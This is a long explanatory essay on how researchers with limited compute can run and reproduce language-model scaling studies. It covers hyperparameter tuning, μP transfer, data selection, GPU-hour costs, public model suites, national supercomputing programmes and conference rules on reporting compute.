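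In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and calculated how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The two designs' scaling laws have different slopes, so the gap should keep growing as the loss falls.

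The team estimates by extrapolation that, at the compute of a notable 2023 model, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers produced a 352-fold gain. Dividing compute better between model size and data adds another factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress in the team's reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer with a small budget would have gained far less from the same discoveries.

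The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a compute-optimal run at that size takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, over 100,000 times as much, so it depends on the kind of extrapolation that has misled other researchers. The LSTM might also improve with better tuning, since little has been published on how to scale one.

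The experiments show that tiny models can reveal a gain that grows with scale, if researchers train several sizes and compare the slopes. Reassuringly, more ordinary improvements gave about the same gain at every size tested. A Transformer without the improvements of recent years, such as newer activation functions and position encodings, had almost the same slope as a modern one.

Showing that the Transformer worked well did not take a huge budget either. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced it, estimates that training its larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is about two A100-days. But this is a favourable example, because the Transformer became well known by doing well in early tests. Researchers have probably already abandoned any design that looks poor in small models but would excel in large ones.

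### The case for tuning small models harder

Lourie and colleagues argue that small experiments have a bad reputation mainly because researchers tune small models too little. They did almost 3,500 runs with models of four sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters, and chose the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and four other hyperparameters at random for each run. They fitted a scaling law to the best results, checked their methods on models with 67 and 134 million parameters, and kept models with 268 million parameters for the final test.

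With 4 hyperparameter settings per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one. With 64, a law was clear but predicted the larger models' results poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Most studies do far less tuning than this, although a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU.

Other choices improved a law that was already visible. Letting the learning rate decay, for example, cut the squared error of the test predictions by 98 per cent. How Lourie's team counted parameters made little difference to its predictions of the loss. Counting mattered more for Porian and colleagues because they were looking for the best model size. The loss changes very little near that size, so a law can predict the loss well and still give a model size that is much too large.

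Small models need more tuning than large ones because a smaller share of their settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 73 per cent chance of including at least one such setting at the larger size, but only a 28 per cent chance at the smaller size, where it takes 16 tries to reach 73 per cent.

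This target is quite loose. At about four and a half characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is a difference of roughly 0.3 nats in the loss per token. That is half the predicted improvement from a 300-million-parameter model to one of 3 billion. Losses also get closer together as models improve, so a fixed margin will include more settings at larger sizes even if tuning gets no easier in relative terms.

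A second measurement avoids that objection. Near the best setting, the share of random settings whose loss is within ε of the best is proportional to ε^(γ/2). Here γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which a change noticeably worsens the loss. Halving ε leaves a quarter as many acceptable settings if γ is 4, but about 70 per cent as many if γ is 1. The researchers' estimates of γ fell towards 1 as models grew, so the larger models were easier to tune.

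The accurate law still covers a limited range. The test models were about eight times as large as the largest ones in the fit, and Chinchilla is about 260 times as large as the test models. Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating much further is unsafe. When they fitted the law repeatedly to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but levelled off at very different losses. They therefore recommend comparing two methods at scales where there are measurements, rather than choosing between them by their predicted loss at a distant scale.

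### Where to put the normalisation layers

They tested this advice on a question that had taken the field almost three years to settle. The original Transformer added each block's input to its output and normalised the sum, which is called post-norm. Later models instead normalise the input to each block, which is called pre-norm. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. Theoretical work in 2020 showed that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training, and the field adopted it.

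Lourie and colleagues compared the two at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They asked four questions:

- Had the search found the best settings? It had for both, but good settings were much rarer for post-norm.
- Did tuning get easier with size? It clearly did for pre-norm. For post-norm it improved only slightly, and many settings still ended up at the same poor loss.
- Did models with the same loss do equally well on other tests? They did, whichever arrangement they used.
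- Did a law fitted to the two smaller sizes predict the third? It did so very well for pre-norm and reasonably well for post-norm.

Pre-norm also scaled better across the sizes tested. At the two smaller sizes, post-norm was tuned over about four times as many settings as pre-norm, so insufficient tuning probably doesn't explain its worse results.

The extrapolated laws were much less decisive. If each arrangement had its own floor, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm beyond the sizes tested. If they shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The data were not enough to tell which assumption was right, so the case for pre-norm rests on the measured range and on how hard post-norm was to tune. This is also an easier test than an open question would be, because we already know that pre-norm won. A researcher in 2018 with the same results would have had good reason to choose pre-norm for the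 next experiment, but less reason to be sure about models a thousand times larger.

The method also assumes that two models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they reach the same loss. Zhao and colleagues found an exception when they replaced the softmax, the function that makes a token's attention weights add up to one, with a simpler function. This variant's loss was only 2.4 per cent above the baseline's, but its average test accuracy was 16 percentage points lower. For comparison, the baseline gained only 1.6 points when it grew from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters. Most of their other variants showed no such mismatch, so the assumption seems safest for changes that don't alter attention. Researchers can check it with little compute by running the finished models on a few tests.

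### Carrying settings to a larger model

A group that has tuned a small model thoroughly can't repeat the search on a large one, and the best settings usually change with model size. Maximal update parametrisation (μP) is a set of rules that keeps the best learning rate about the same as a model gets wider.

A learning rate that works for a narrow network can be too high for a wider one because the changes to individual weights add up. With Adam, each weight changes by roughly the learning rate at every step, regardless of its gradient's size. A unit in a layer of width n sums n inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. If all n weight changes push the sum in the same direction, the unit's output changes by about n times the learning rate. A learning rate that is right for a width of 256 therefore causes changes eight times too large at a width of 2,048.

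μP divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by their width and adjusts the starting weights and the output layer to match. An update then has about the same effect on the layers' outputs at every width, and a researcher can find the best learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it. In *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The result outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as the final training run. The original method dealt mainly with width. Later versions extend it to depth, batch size and the length of training.

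Another approach is to find the best settings at several small sizes and fit a curve through them. Porian and colleagues did this for the learning rate and batch size with models of 5 to 108 million parameters, and the resulting rules worked at 901 million. Their search used 2.04 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 19 A100-days. They concluded that models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough, which would have taken little more than one A100-day. The trends became clear only after they also tried longer running averages of squared gradients in Adam. The usual average covers about 20 steps, which is too few when batches are small and gradients noisy.

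According to Lourie and colleagues, many such methods work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their settings. They are good enough for training a decent model but less reliable for comparing methods that differ by 1 or 2 per cent in loss, as the dispute over Muon's advantage in large models showed.

The same issue affects the unstable variants that Zhao and colleagues found. Their 1.2- and 3-billion-parameter models used the same learning rate, although the larger one was 1.5 times as wide. μP would have cut the rate by a third. This might have stabilised HybridNorm or made no difference, and the team acknowledges that a retuned recipe could stabilise the failed variants. When a method works in a small model but fails in a large one with the same settings, it is worth checking the settings before blaming the method.

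### Choosing between datasets

The comparisons so far have been between models trained on the same data. If the data changes, loss is no longer a fair measure, because a dataset of simple, repetitive text gives a low loss without making the model more capable. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their method to changes in the model or its training procedure.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues (2025) studied how well small runs identify better data. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 datasets, with three seeds, and scored them on tests of knowledge and reasoning. For about 80 per cent of dataset pairs, the dataset that did better with a 150-million-parameter model also did better at 1 billion parameters. Guessing would be right for 50 per cent.

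DataDecide also tested eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several small model sizes and extrapolating to 1 billion parameters. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets by their results at one small size. This is consistent with other researchers' findings about extrapolation, since fitting a curve adds errors and choosing a dataset requires only a ranking.

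How Magnusson and colleagues scored the small models also mattered. A small model often scores close to chance on a hard multiple-choice test, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how good its training data is. But the probability it gives to the correct answer can rise before that answer becomes its first choice. Using measures of this kind, the team could predict which dataset was better on several common tests more than 80 per cent of the time, with 0.01 per cent of the compute of the large runs.

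At the project's 100 tokens per parameter, training a 150-million-parameter model on each of the 25 datasets would take about 31 A100-days, against roughly 1,400 for the same comparison at 1 billion parameters. An error rate of one in five is acceptable for narrowing down a list of datasets, especially as mistakes are most likely between datasets of similar quality, but it is too high to support a published claim that one dataset is better than another. The test also went up to only 1 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the same order would hold at 70 billion.

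### When the gain survives and the explanation doesn't

*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a method's benefit carried over to larger models but the explanation for it did not, even though an explanation might seem more likely to carry over than a number. Earlier researchers had found that language models learn faster if they first train briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets of several kinds. They thought the brackets taught the model about nested structure, which helped it learn grammar. They had tested this on models of up to 1 billion parameters, usually with less than 2 billion tokens of real text.

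Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the experiment at 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters with four mixtures of training text, using 21 billion tokens for each run. Warming up on brackets raised the average score on ten tests by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations. The average gain was 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion, so it did not shrink with size. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text had almost no effect, so the gain came from the brackets. In a longer run at 3 billion parameters, the bracket warm-up saved at least 21 billion tokens of training. A smaller set of experiments at 7 billion also showed a gain.

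The results gave less support to the grammar explanation, since models that gained more on the ten tests were not consistently better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The artificial tasks helped when they made the model better at retrieving something from much earlier in the text, which matching a distant bracket also requires.

It isn't clear that model size was the cause. The mismatch between grammar and test scores was not confined to the largest models, so the original explanation may have been wrong at every size. If so, a better experiment on small models could have exposed the error. A group with a few GPUs could have started by comparing brackets with an artificial task that needs memory but has no nested structure.

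## Who can run scaling studies?

In a scaling study, researchers train models at several sizes to fit a scaling law or to see whether a result changes with size. Lourie and colleagues needed about 256 hyperparameter settings per size before their law became accurate, so 256 runs per size is a reasonable first estimate of the compute needed for careful work.

### The price of 256 settings

Training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 120N² FLOP. For a model with 34 million parameters, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 19 minutes on an A100 at 40 per cent utilisation. The table extends the calculation to larger models.

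| Model size | One run | 256 runs | On one A100 | On eight A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 19 minutes | 79 GPU-hours | 3.3 days | 10 hours |
| 134 million | 4.8 hours | 1,230 GPU-hours | 51 days | 6.4 days |
| 268 million | 19 hours | 4,900 GPU-hours | 7 months | 26 days |
| 1 billion | 11 days | 68,000 GPU-hours | 7.8 years | 1 year |

One GPU is enough to run the search at 34 million parameters, and at 134 million if the researcher can wait. At 268 million, the search takes most of a month on a server with eight GPUs. At 1 billion, it needs a cluster and would take about three weeks on 128 A100s. Renting H100s at the October 2026 price would cost roughly $70 at 34 million parameters, $4,200 at 268 million and $59,000 at 1 billion.

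These are minimum figures, and the smallest models exceed them most because they give a GPU too little work at once to keep it busy. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) lists the GPU-hours used to train Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The figures appear to be for single runs on 300 billion tokens, since they are close to those of Pythia's original developers. The 6ND formula then gives a utilisation of 7 per cent at 14 million parameters, 14 per cent at 31 million and 28 per cent at 1 billion. At 14 per cent, the search at 34 million parameters would take about 220 GPU-hours instead of 79, which is still only nine days on one A100.

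Training the 1-billion-parameter model took 5,700 A100-hours, or 238 days on a single A100, more than three times as long as the best-case estimate by Khandelwal and colleagues.

Larger models are easier to tune, so researchers don't need to try 256 settings at every size. Errors at the ends of the size range also distort an extrapolation more than errors in the middle. Lourie and colleagues use both facts in a method for dividing a budget among sizes, but have not yet tested it.

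A small group could follow the same logic without using the exact method. It could try 256 settings at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, 16 settings at 134 million and 4 at 268 million. This would take about 260 GPU-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, or 11 days on one A100, and perhaps a month at the utilisation that Elgaar and Amiri reached. A student with one GPU can therefore fit a scaling law, as long as the question can be studied with models of this size.

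### What published studies used

University researchers publish scaling studies, but the larger ones use far more than the four GPUs that the typical survey respondent has. The table gives four recent examples. The first two totals are estimates from the 6ND formula, assuming 40 per cent utilisation, and the third is the reported hours per run multiplied by the number of main runs.

| Study | Institutions | Model sizes | GPU-hours |
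|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues, on normalisation layers | Meta, New York University | 4 to 134 million | about 1,400 (A100) |
| Uzunoglu and colleagues, on text length | Johns Hopkins University | 20 to 750 million | about 1,500 (A100) |
| Elgaar and Amiri, on data order | University of Massachusetts Lowell | 14 million to 1 billion | about 29,000 (A100) and 24,000 (RTX 2080 Ti) |
| Mallik and colleagues, on warmstarting | five German and Finnish institutions and a company | 14 million to 1.2 billion | 39,000 to 50,000 (mostly L40S) |

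The two studies with smaller budgets tested whether a pattern holds across model sizes. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models at four sizes with seven context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), from 512 to 32,768 tokens. They trained each of the 28 models on 10 billion tokens. At every size, longer windows improved results up to a point and then made them worse. Scores on language-understanding and multiple-choice tests peaked at around 2,048 tokens, and prediction of ordinary text at around 8,192. The team used one seed and kept the settings the same for all windows at a given size, which leaves some doubt about small differences, but a curve with the same shape at four sizes is unlikely to be due to chance.

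The 28 runs would take about 1,000 A100-hours by the 6ND formula. The extra attention computation for long texts probably adds about 500 more. A server with eight A100s could finish the runs in a little over a week.

Warmstarting means starting a larger model from the weights of a smaller, already trained one. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, trained 182 language models to find out when this saves compute. It worked most reliably when the larger model was about twice the size of the smaller one and was trained on no more than 20 tokens per parameter.

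At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that this study's 182 runs would take about 3,500 A100-hours. They took at least ten times as many hours on L40S cards, which have a similar peak speed. A single model of 286 million parameters took 12 to 16 GPU-days, while the formula predicts less than one. The team estimated its total from the hardware allocated to each run and the usual length of a run, so the total would include any time the cards spent on evaluation or waiting. A group that runs ordinary research code on a shared cluster will probably need several times as many GPU-hours as the formula predicts.

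Even with that much compute, Mallik and colleagues could not tune every model. They tuned the learning rate and batch size at 14, 32 and 77 million parameters, then used μP to transfer the settings. To check how well this worked, they searched exhaustively on an artificial regression problem, using networks of at most 3.5 million parameters. They tried up to 216 settings for each method at the larger widths and 720 at the smallest. The regression experiments took about 10,000 CPU-hours in total and no GPUs. The transferred settings came close to the best in the full search. This is some evidence, though no guarantee, that transfer also works for language models, which the team did not have enough compute to test directly.

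The warmstarting study credits Baden-Württemberg's bwHPC programme, which provides computing to the state's universities, and the German Research Foundation. With four GPUs, the study would have taken more than a year. Lourie and colleagues used New York University's own cluster.

Elgaar and Amiri had 64 RTX 2080 Ti gaming cards and 16 A100s. They sorted the training text by simple linguistic scores, such as the variety of verbs in a passage, and compared the result with random order. Sorting made training steadier in small models, but the difference mostly disappeared by 410 million parameters. At 1 billion parameters, they had enough compute to test only two of the four orderings.

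Most of their expense came from the length of the runs. Training a 14-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens uses over 21,000 tokens per parameter. The data orderings gave similar results at 10 to 60 billion tokens, and the small models trained in random order got worse only later. A study at 20 tokens per parameter would have missed the effect. The price in the first table therefore applies only to questions that can be answered with short training runs.

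Hoffmann and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, training more than 400 models at DeepMind. One of the largest had 16 billion parameters. Training it on even 5 billion tokens, the smallest amount of text in the study, would take one A100 more than six weeks, and its training state of about 256 GB would fill the memory of more than three A100s.

### Reusing models that others have trained

A group can avoid most of the computation by studying a public suite, a set of related models released together. Running a model takes much less compute than training it. For example, testing 154 saved versions of Pythia-1B on 10 million tokens each would take about seven A100-hours, whereas Elgaar and Amiri used 5,700 A100-hours to train the model.

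| Suite | Led by | What a researcher can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at many points in training |
| DataDecide | Allen Institute for AI | 25 datasets, sizes up to 1 billion, three seeds |
| Gemstones | University of Maryland | widths and depths, up to 2 billion |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | sizes from 1 to 32 billion, and several generations of recipe |
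| Marin | Stanford University | a growing public record of training experiments, including failures |

Researchers can use each suite to study what its developers varied. Pythia models of different sizes saw the same text in the same order, so a researcher can study when each learned a particular fact. DataDecide is suited to studying the choice of training data. A later project, PolyPythias, retrained the five smallest Pythia sizes with new random seeds, so researchers can check whether a surprising result was due to chance.

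The Pythia developers' other choices limit what anyone can conclude from the models. All of them were trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had far more tokens per parameter than the largest, which had only 25. A difference between two finished models could therefore come from their size or from how long they were trained relative to their size. Using earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training) doesn't fully solve this, because their learning rate was still high, so they are probably worse than models whose learning-rate schedules ended at that point.

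In *Gemstones* (2025), McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried to make a suite more flexible by varying the models' shape and adding runs with a different learning rate or an early decay. They released more than 4,000 checkpoints and found that the recommended model shape and size could change a good deal depending on which checkpoints they included in the fit. They trained the models on Frontier, a US government supercomputer.

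OLMo's data and code are public, but its model generations differ in several ways at once. As Elgaar and Amiri describe, OLMo 2 added a shorter second stage of training with more high-quality text, and Olmo 3 added a further stage for long texts. If a newer model does better than an older one of the same size, a researcher can't tell from the final scores alone which change was responsible. Marin has the advantage of publishing its experiments' plans and results, so outsiders can see what failed as well as what worked.

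Researchers cannot use a model suite to test an optimiser or layer that its developers never tried. They also cannot assume that the developers tuned every model size equally well, and uneven tuning can distort a scaling law.

Missing information about training also limits what researchers can learn from downloaded checkpoints. In their warmstarting study, Mallik and colleagues counted the compute used to train a downloaded checkpoint as zero, because its users often don't know how much that was. This is sensible for someone who just wants a larger model. But when the team included the compute for training its own small models, the advantage of warmstarting shrank, and it vanished at the two largest budgets. Researchers can use a checkpoint with an unknown history to test whether downloading it saves them compute, but not whether training a small model first is a good plan overall.

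### Scaling laws from existing models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combines data from about 100 public models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Some families use compute more efficiently than others. A newer family may do as well as an older one with far less compute, so a single curve through all the models would fit badly.

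The method first reduces each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few numbers that summarise most of the differences between models. In the simplest case there is one such number, S, which roughly measures general ability. Within a family f, it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ log C + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. The second step relates S to the score on a harder task:

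score = h / (1 + e^−(βS + α))

This S-shaped curve is flat for weak models, rises, and levels off at h. The constants h, β and α are the same for all families, so the curve can be fitted using models from every family. The researchers could use it to predict how stronger models would do on tasks where weaker ones had barely begun to improve. For instance, scores on simpler benchmarks predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent.

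This approach requires no training, and many of the scores are already public. It suits questions about what models can do at a given level of general ability, or how much a prompting method helps as models improve.

Fitting scaling laws to released models is much weaker on questions of cause. Llama and Qwen differ in data, architecture, tokenizer and training settings, and all of these differences affect the fitted values of θ and ν for each family. The fit can show that one family is more efficient but not why. It also can't assess a method that no released model uses, so an academic who invents an optimiser still has to train models with it. If developers let test questions into their training data, the measured capability S will be too high, and if they don't disclose their compute, the first equation can't be used for that family.

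### National computing programmes

Groups that need to do their own runs can apply for time on public supercomputers. In the United States, AI researchers mainly do this through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects them with computers, data and models from government and companies. It began as a two-year pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent, according to Government Executive (2026).

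In September 2026, the National Science Foundation announced an operations centre for NAIRR, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The award is $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That is more than Harvard may spend on its second cluster, but it pays for coordination, a national portal, training and user support rather than a new machine. In 2023, a federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full programme.

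NSF counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners in the NAIRR pilot. Bruch counts about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. These totals show that NAIRR reaches many people, but they give little evidence of how well it supports scaling studies, because a project could be a class that needs a few GPU-hours or a group that needs 50,000.

The largest machine in Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR), Isambard-AI, has 5,448 GH200 chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Each chip contains a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) reports that the second machine, Dawn, has 1,024 Intel GPUs and that £1 billion has been committed to expanding the programme at least twentyfold by 2030.

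If every chip ran all year, Isambard-AI would supply 48 million GPU-hours. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports around 1,000 projects in the first year. The average project could therefore have used at most 48,000 GPU-hours, about as many as the warmstarting study used, although one team used 180,000.

The government's evaluation of AIRR, published in November 2026, covers 414 projects from 43 universities. Salmon reports that most users in its survey thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. The evaluation also found that capacity had met demand. This seems to conflict with the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*, which describes every call for access as oversubscribed. The two may measure different things, since a programme can serve the projects it accepts well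 while turning others away.

Estimates of national demand are less helpful. Salmon cites a separate report that puts British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, with national programmes meeting about 15 per cent. The lower figure would require almost four million H100s running all year, and national programmes would have to supply over half a million of them. Isambard-AI has about a hundredth as many, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong.

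Switzerland has concentrated more of its compute on a shared effort. Its national machine, Alps, has 10,752 GH200 chips, and the Swiss AI Initiative, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, started with more than 10 million GPU-hours. In 2025, the initiative released Apertus, an open-recipe model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, training it would take about 4.4 million H100-hours, assuming 40 per cent utilisation. The same compute could instead go to many scaling studies, enough for about 200 searches of 256 settings at 1 billion parameters.

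The European Union's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, offers researchers time on several machines. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 GH200 chips, Leonardo in Italy about 14,000 GPUs based on the A100, and LUMI in Finland about 12,000 AMD GPUs. These totals aren't directly comparable, because code written for NVIDIA GPUs may need work before it runs well on AMD GPUs or on Dawn's Intel GPUs. For a group with an unusual model design, that work could take longer than the experiments.

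### Are the allocations large and long enough?

Britain's funding agency, UKRI, has published the size of its awards, so readers can compare them with what a study requires. Its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a Gateway route for first-time users and tests, its *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes an Innovator route for larger projects, and its *AIRR compute opportunity* describes a call for AI in science.

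| Route | GPU-hours | Time limit | GPUs in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 |
| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | 6 months | 46 to 228 |

On Isambard-AI, even the smallest route, Gateway, can support a modest scaling study. At 40 per cent utilisation, 256 settings at 268 million parameters would take about 1,550 hours on H100-class chips, and Gateway allows over six times that. The same search at 1 billion parameters would take about 21,600 hours, which is above the Gateway limit but below the Innovator minimum. Adding seeds or a second method could raise the total to that minimum, and less efficient code would also do so. An Innovator award could also cover the whole warmstarting study, especially as GH200 chips are faster than the L40S.

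The largest awards could support work closer in scale to that of the companies. A million GPU-hours would be enough to train Chinchilla about twice. But the call gives priority to fields such as materials science, nuclear fusion and medical research, so a study of optimisers may have trouble qualifying.

The length of an award is a tighter limit than its size. The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days, about a month longer than a Gateway award. A group can run the 256 settings side by side, but it has to debug the code first, and it can choose the larger runs only after seeing the results of the smaller ones. Reviewers may ask for another model size months later, when the award has ended. EuroHPC's regular calls award compute time for a year, which gives groups more time for these steps. UKRI's awards also come without money, so the group has to pay the person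 who runs the experiments from another source.

The wait before an award starts also matters. In slides drawing on a presentation by Christopher Woods, Alam (2025) warns that annual calls can leave research outdated before the researchers get access, and argues for a process that takes days or weeks. A group with its own GPUs can run the smaller experiments in a scaling study while it waits, and apply only for the large runs.

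Academics will also face more competition for these machines. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups submitted more than 200 applications in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU-hours in total. Isambard-AI would need almost a year and a half to supply that much, even if it ran nothing else. Applicants have little reason to ask for less than they might use, so the total probably overstates what they need. The fund still responded by doubling the AIRR compute available to the start-ups it supports.

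## What do compute limits do to reproducibility?

People use "reproduce" for three activities that need very different amounts of compute. The first is to rerun the original code on the original data. This tests whether the published numbers come from that code, but any bug in it will have the same effect again. The second is to repeat the experiment independently, with new code written from the paper's description. Matching results are then stronger evidence, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. The third is to audit a claim without training anything, using the released model, the logs, or the numbers and figures in the paper.

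The table shows what a lab with one GPU could do for two models with public training recipes. L20-Edu-135M is the small model that Li trained on a single GPU. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 11 trillion tokens.

| | L20-Edu-135M | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | 3 days on one L20 for the main stage | 25 years on one H100 |
| Repeat independently | the same, plus debugging and tuning | longer still |
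| Audit | minutes to score the released model on its six tests | possible, since the weights take up only about 6 GB |

Li released the configuration files, the raw test outputs and a log with 1,903 readings of the training loss. A second group could compare its own loss with the original during training and stop after a few hours if the two diverge. Li processed the training text locally and did not redistribute it, so the group would first have to rebuild it from the same versions of the public datasets.

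### What papers disclose

Before trying to rerun an experiment, a group needs to know whether its hardware is good enough, but most papers don't include the details needed to judge. Of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues examined, 16.5 per cent gave the number of GPUs, 24.2 per cent the type, and 12.9 per cent the running time. These rates are rough because GPT-4o mini extracted them and may have missed some statements, and because studies that only query a model through an API have no GPUs to report.

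A paper that lists its GPUs may not say how long they ran, so a reader can't tell whether "eight A100s" means an afternoon of computing or three months. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reports a manual check of 240 language-processing papers that named their GPUs. Only 92 (38.3 per cent) gave any indication of how much compute they had used, and they did so in forms too varied to compare.

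Papers also often understate the number of GPUs used. When Hao and colleagues compared the GPU counts in 140 papers with their authors' answers, 65 papers (46.4 per cent) had used more than they stated. A student with four GPUs may choose to build on a paper because it lists four, then find out too late that the project needed more.

### The trials a paper leaves out

Much of the compute used outside the published experiments goes into pilot runs, failed ideas and searches for good settings. *Mesh-Free Convolution* (2026) reports about 140 GPU-hours on an RTX 4090 for the published experiments and 350 for the whole project. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) reports about 200 GPU-hours for the published experiments and 300 for the whole project.

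Rerunning the first project with its published settings takes 140 hours. Applying the method to new data will probably require another search for settings, so 350 hours is a better estimate for that. An independent replication falls somewhere in between, depending on how many details are missing from the paper.

Unreported trials also make a published score hard to match. Suppose a team trains the same model ten times, changing only the random seed, and publishes the best score without mentioning the other nine runs. A reader who repeats the training once has a 10 in 11 chance of getting a lower score, because each of the 11 runs is equally likely to be the best. The reader may then spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist, when a report of all ten runs would have shown that a lower score was likely.

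Researchers can account for all the compute they used when their cluster keeps job records. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) reports GPU-hours taken from such records. The study used 279.6 GPU-hours on A6000 cards, including pilots and check runs, plus about 37 on other GPUs. Its three replicated training runs used only 44.8 of the A6000 hours.

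Total compute is hard to reconstruct after the experiments are finished. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies small transformers that learn tasks such as sorting. The durations of ten of its runs add up to 105 hours, but the runs took place side by side and finished within 11 hours. If they all shared one GPU, they used about 11 GPU-hours, and a reader who saw only the 105-hour figure would overestimate the compute almost tenfold.

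### What conferences ask for

Most of the main conferences now ask about compute, in varying detail. The table combines the rules that Hao and colleagues collected, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with the 2026 rules of CVPR, the largest computer-vision conference.

| Conference | What it asks authors to report |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS | type of hardware, memory, compute per run and in total, and whether the whole project used more |
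| ICML | amount of compute and type of hardware |
| ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL | a shared checklist with more detailed compute questions than the other conferences |
| ICLR, COLM | no compute question, but authors can cover it in an optional reproducibility statement |
| CVPR | type of hardware; the amount of compute is optional |

The NeurIPS checklist has the most useful question about compute for someone planning to repeat an experiment. The current wording, reproduced in the completed checklist in *probly* (2026), mentions preliminary and failed experiments that are not in the paper. According to a copy of the NeurIPS guidelines, the conference rejects papers without the checklist before review, but authors may answer "no". *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) answers "no", explaining that it doesn't report hardware types or running times because every experiment took minutes to hours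 on one CPU or GPU. That answer does little harm to a reader with one GPU, but for a large experiment it would leave out essential information.

CVPR introduced its compute reporting form as a pilot for 2026. Submitting it is mandatory, but authors only have to fill in the hardware and verification sections, which takes about five minutes. One optional section asks for the compute needed to train and evaluate the final model and its strongest baseline, and another asks for the total used in development. Reviewers don't see the form. The conference publishes only aggregate results and deletes the links to individual papers after six months. This confidentiality may encourage honest answers, and the data could show how compute differs between kinds of research. But the data won't help someone reproduce a particular paper unless its authors publish their form.

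The evidence that compute-reporting rules increase disclosure is weak. Hao and colleagues found that conferences with enforced requirements tended to have higher reporting rates, but these conferences also differ in their subjects and authors. Comparing the same conference before and after a rule change would be more convincing. Overall rates were low even though six of the eight conferences in the study have compute questions on their checklists, which suggests that asking is not enough.

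### Open recipes that few can afford to run

Even if a paper disclosed everything, anyone reproducing its results would still have to pay for the hardware. Open-recipe models come with the data, code and settings needed to retrain them, so in principle anyone can check how they were made. Luo and colleagues, who developed Puro-2B, estimated the cost of retraining several of these models.

Each cost estimate was the developer's reported cost if there was one, and otherwise the reported GPU-hours multiplied by a rental price. For OLMoE-1B-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, the calculation was 61,440 H100-hours × $3.25 = $199,680. For SmolLM3-3B it was 221,184 × $3.25 = $718,848. If a developer reported neither cost nor GPU-hours, the compute was estimated with the 6ND formula, usually assuming that an H100 would run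 at 70 per cent utilisation.

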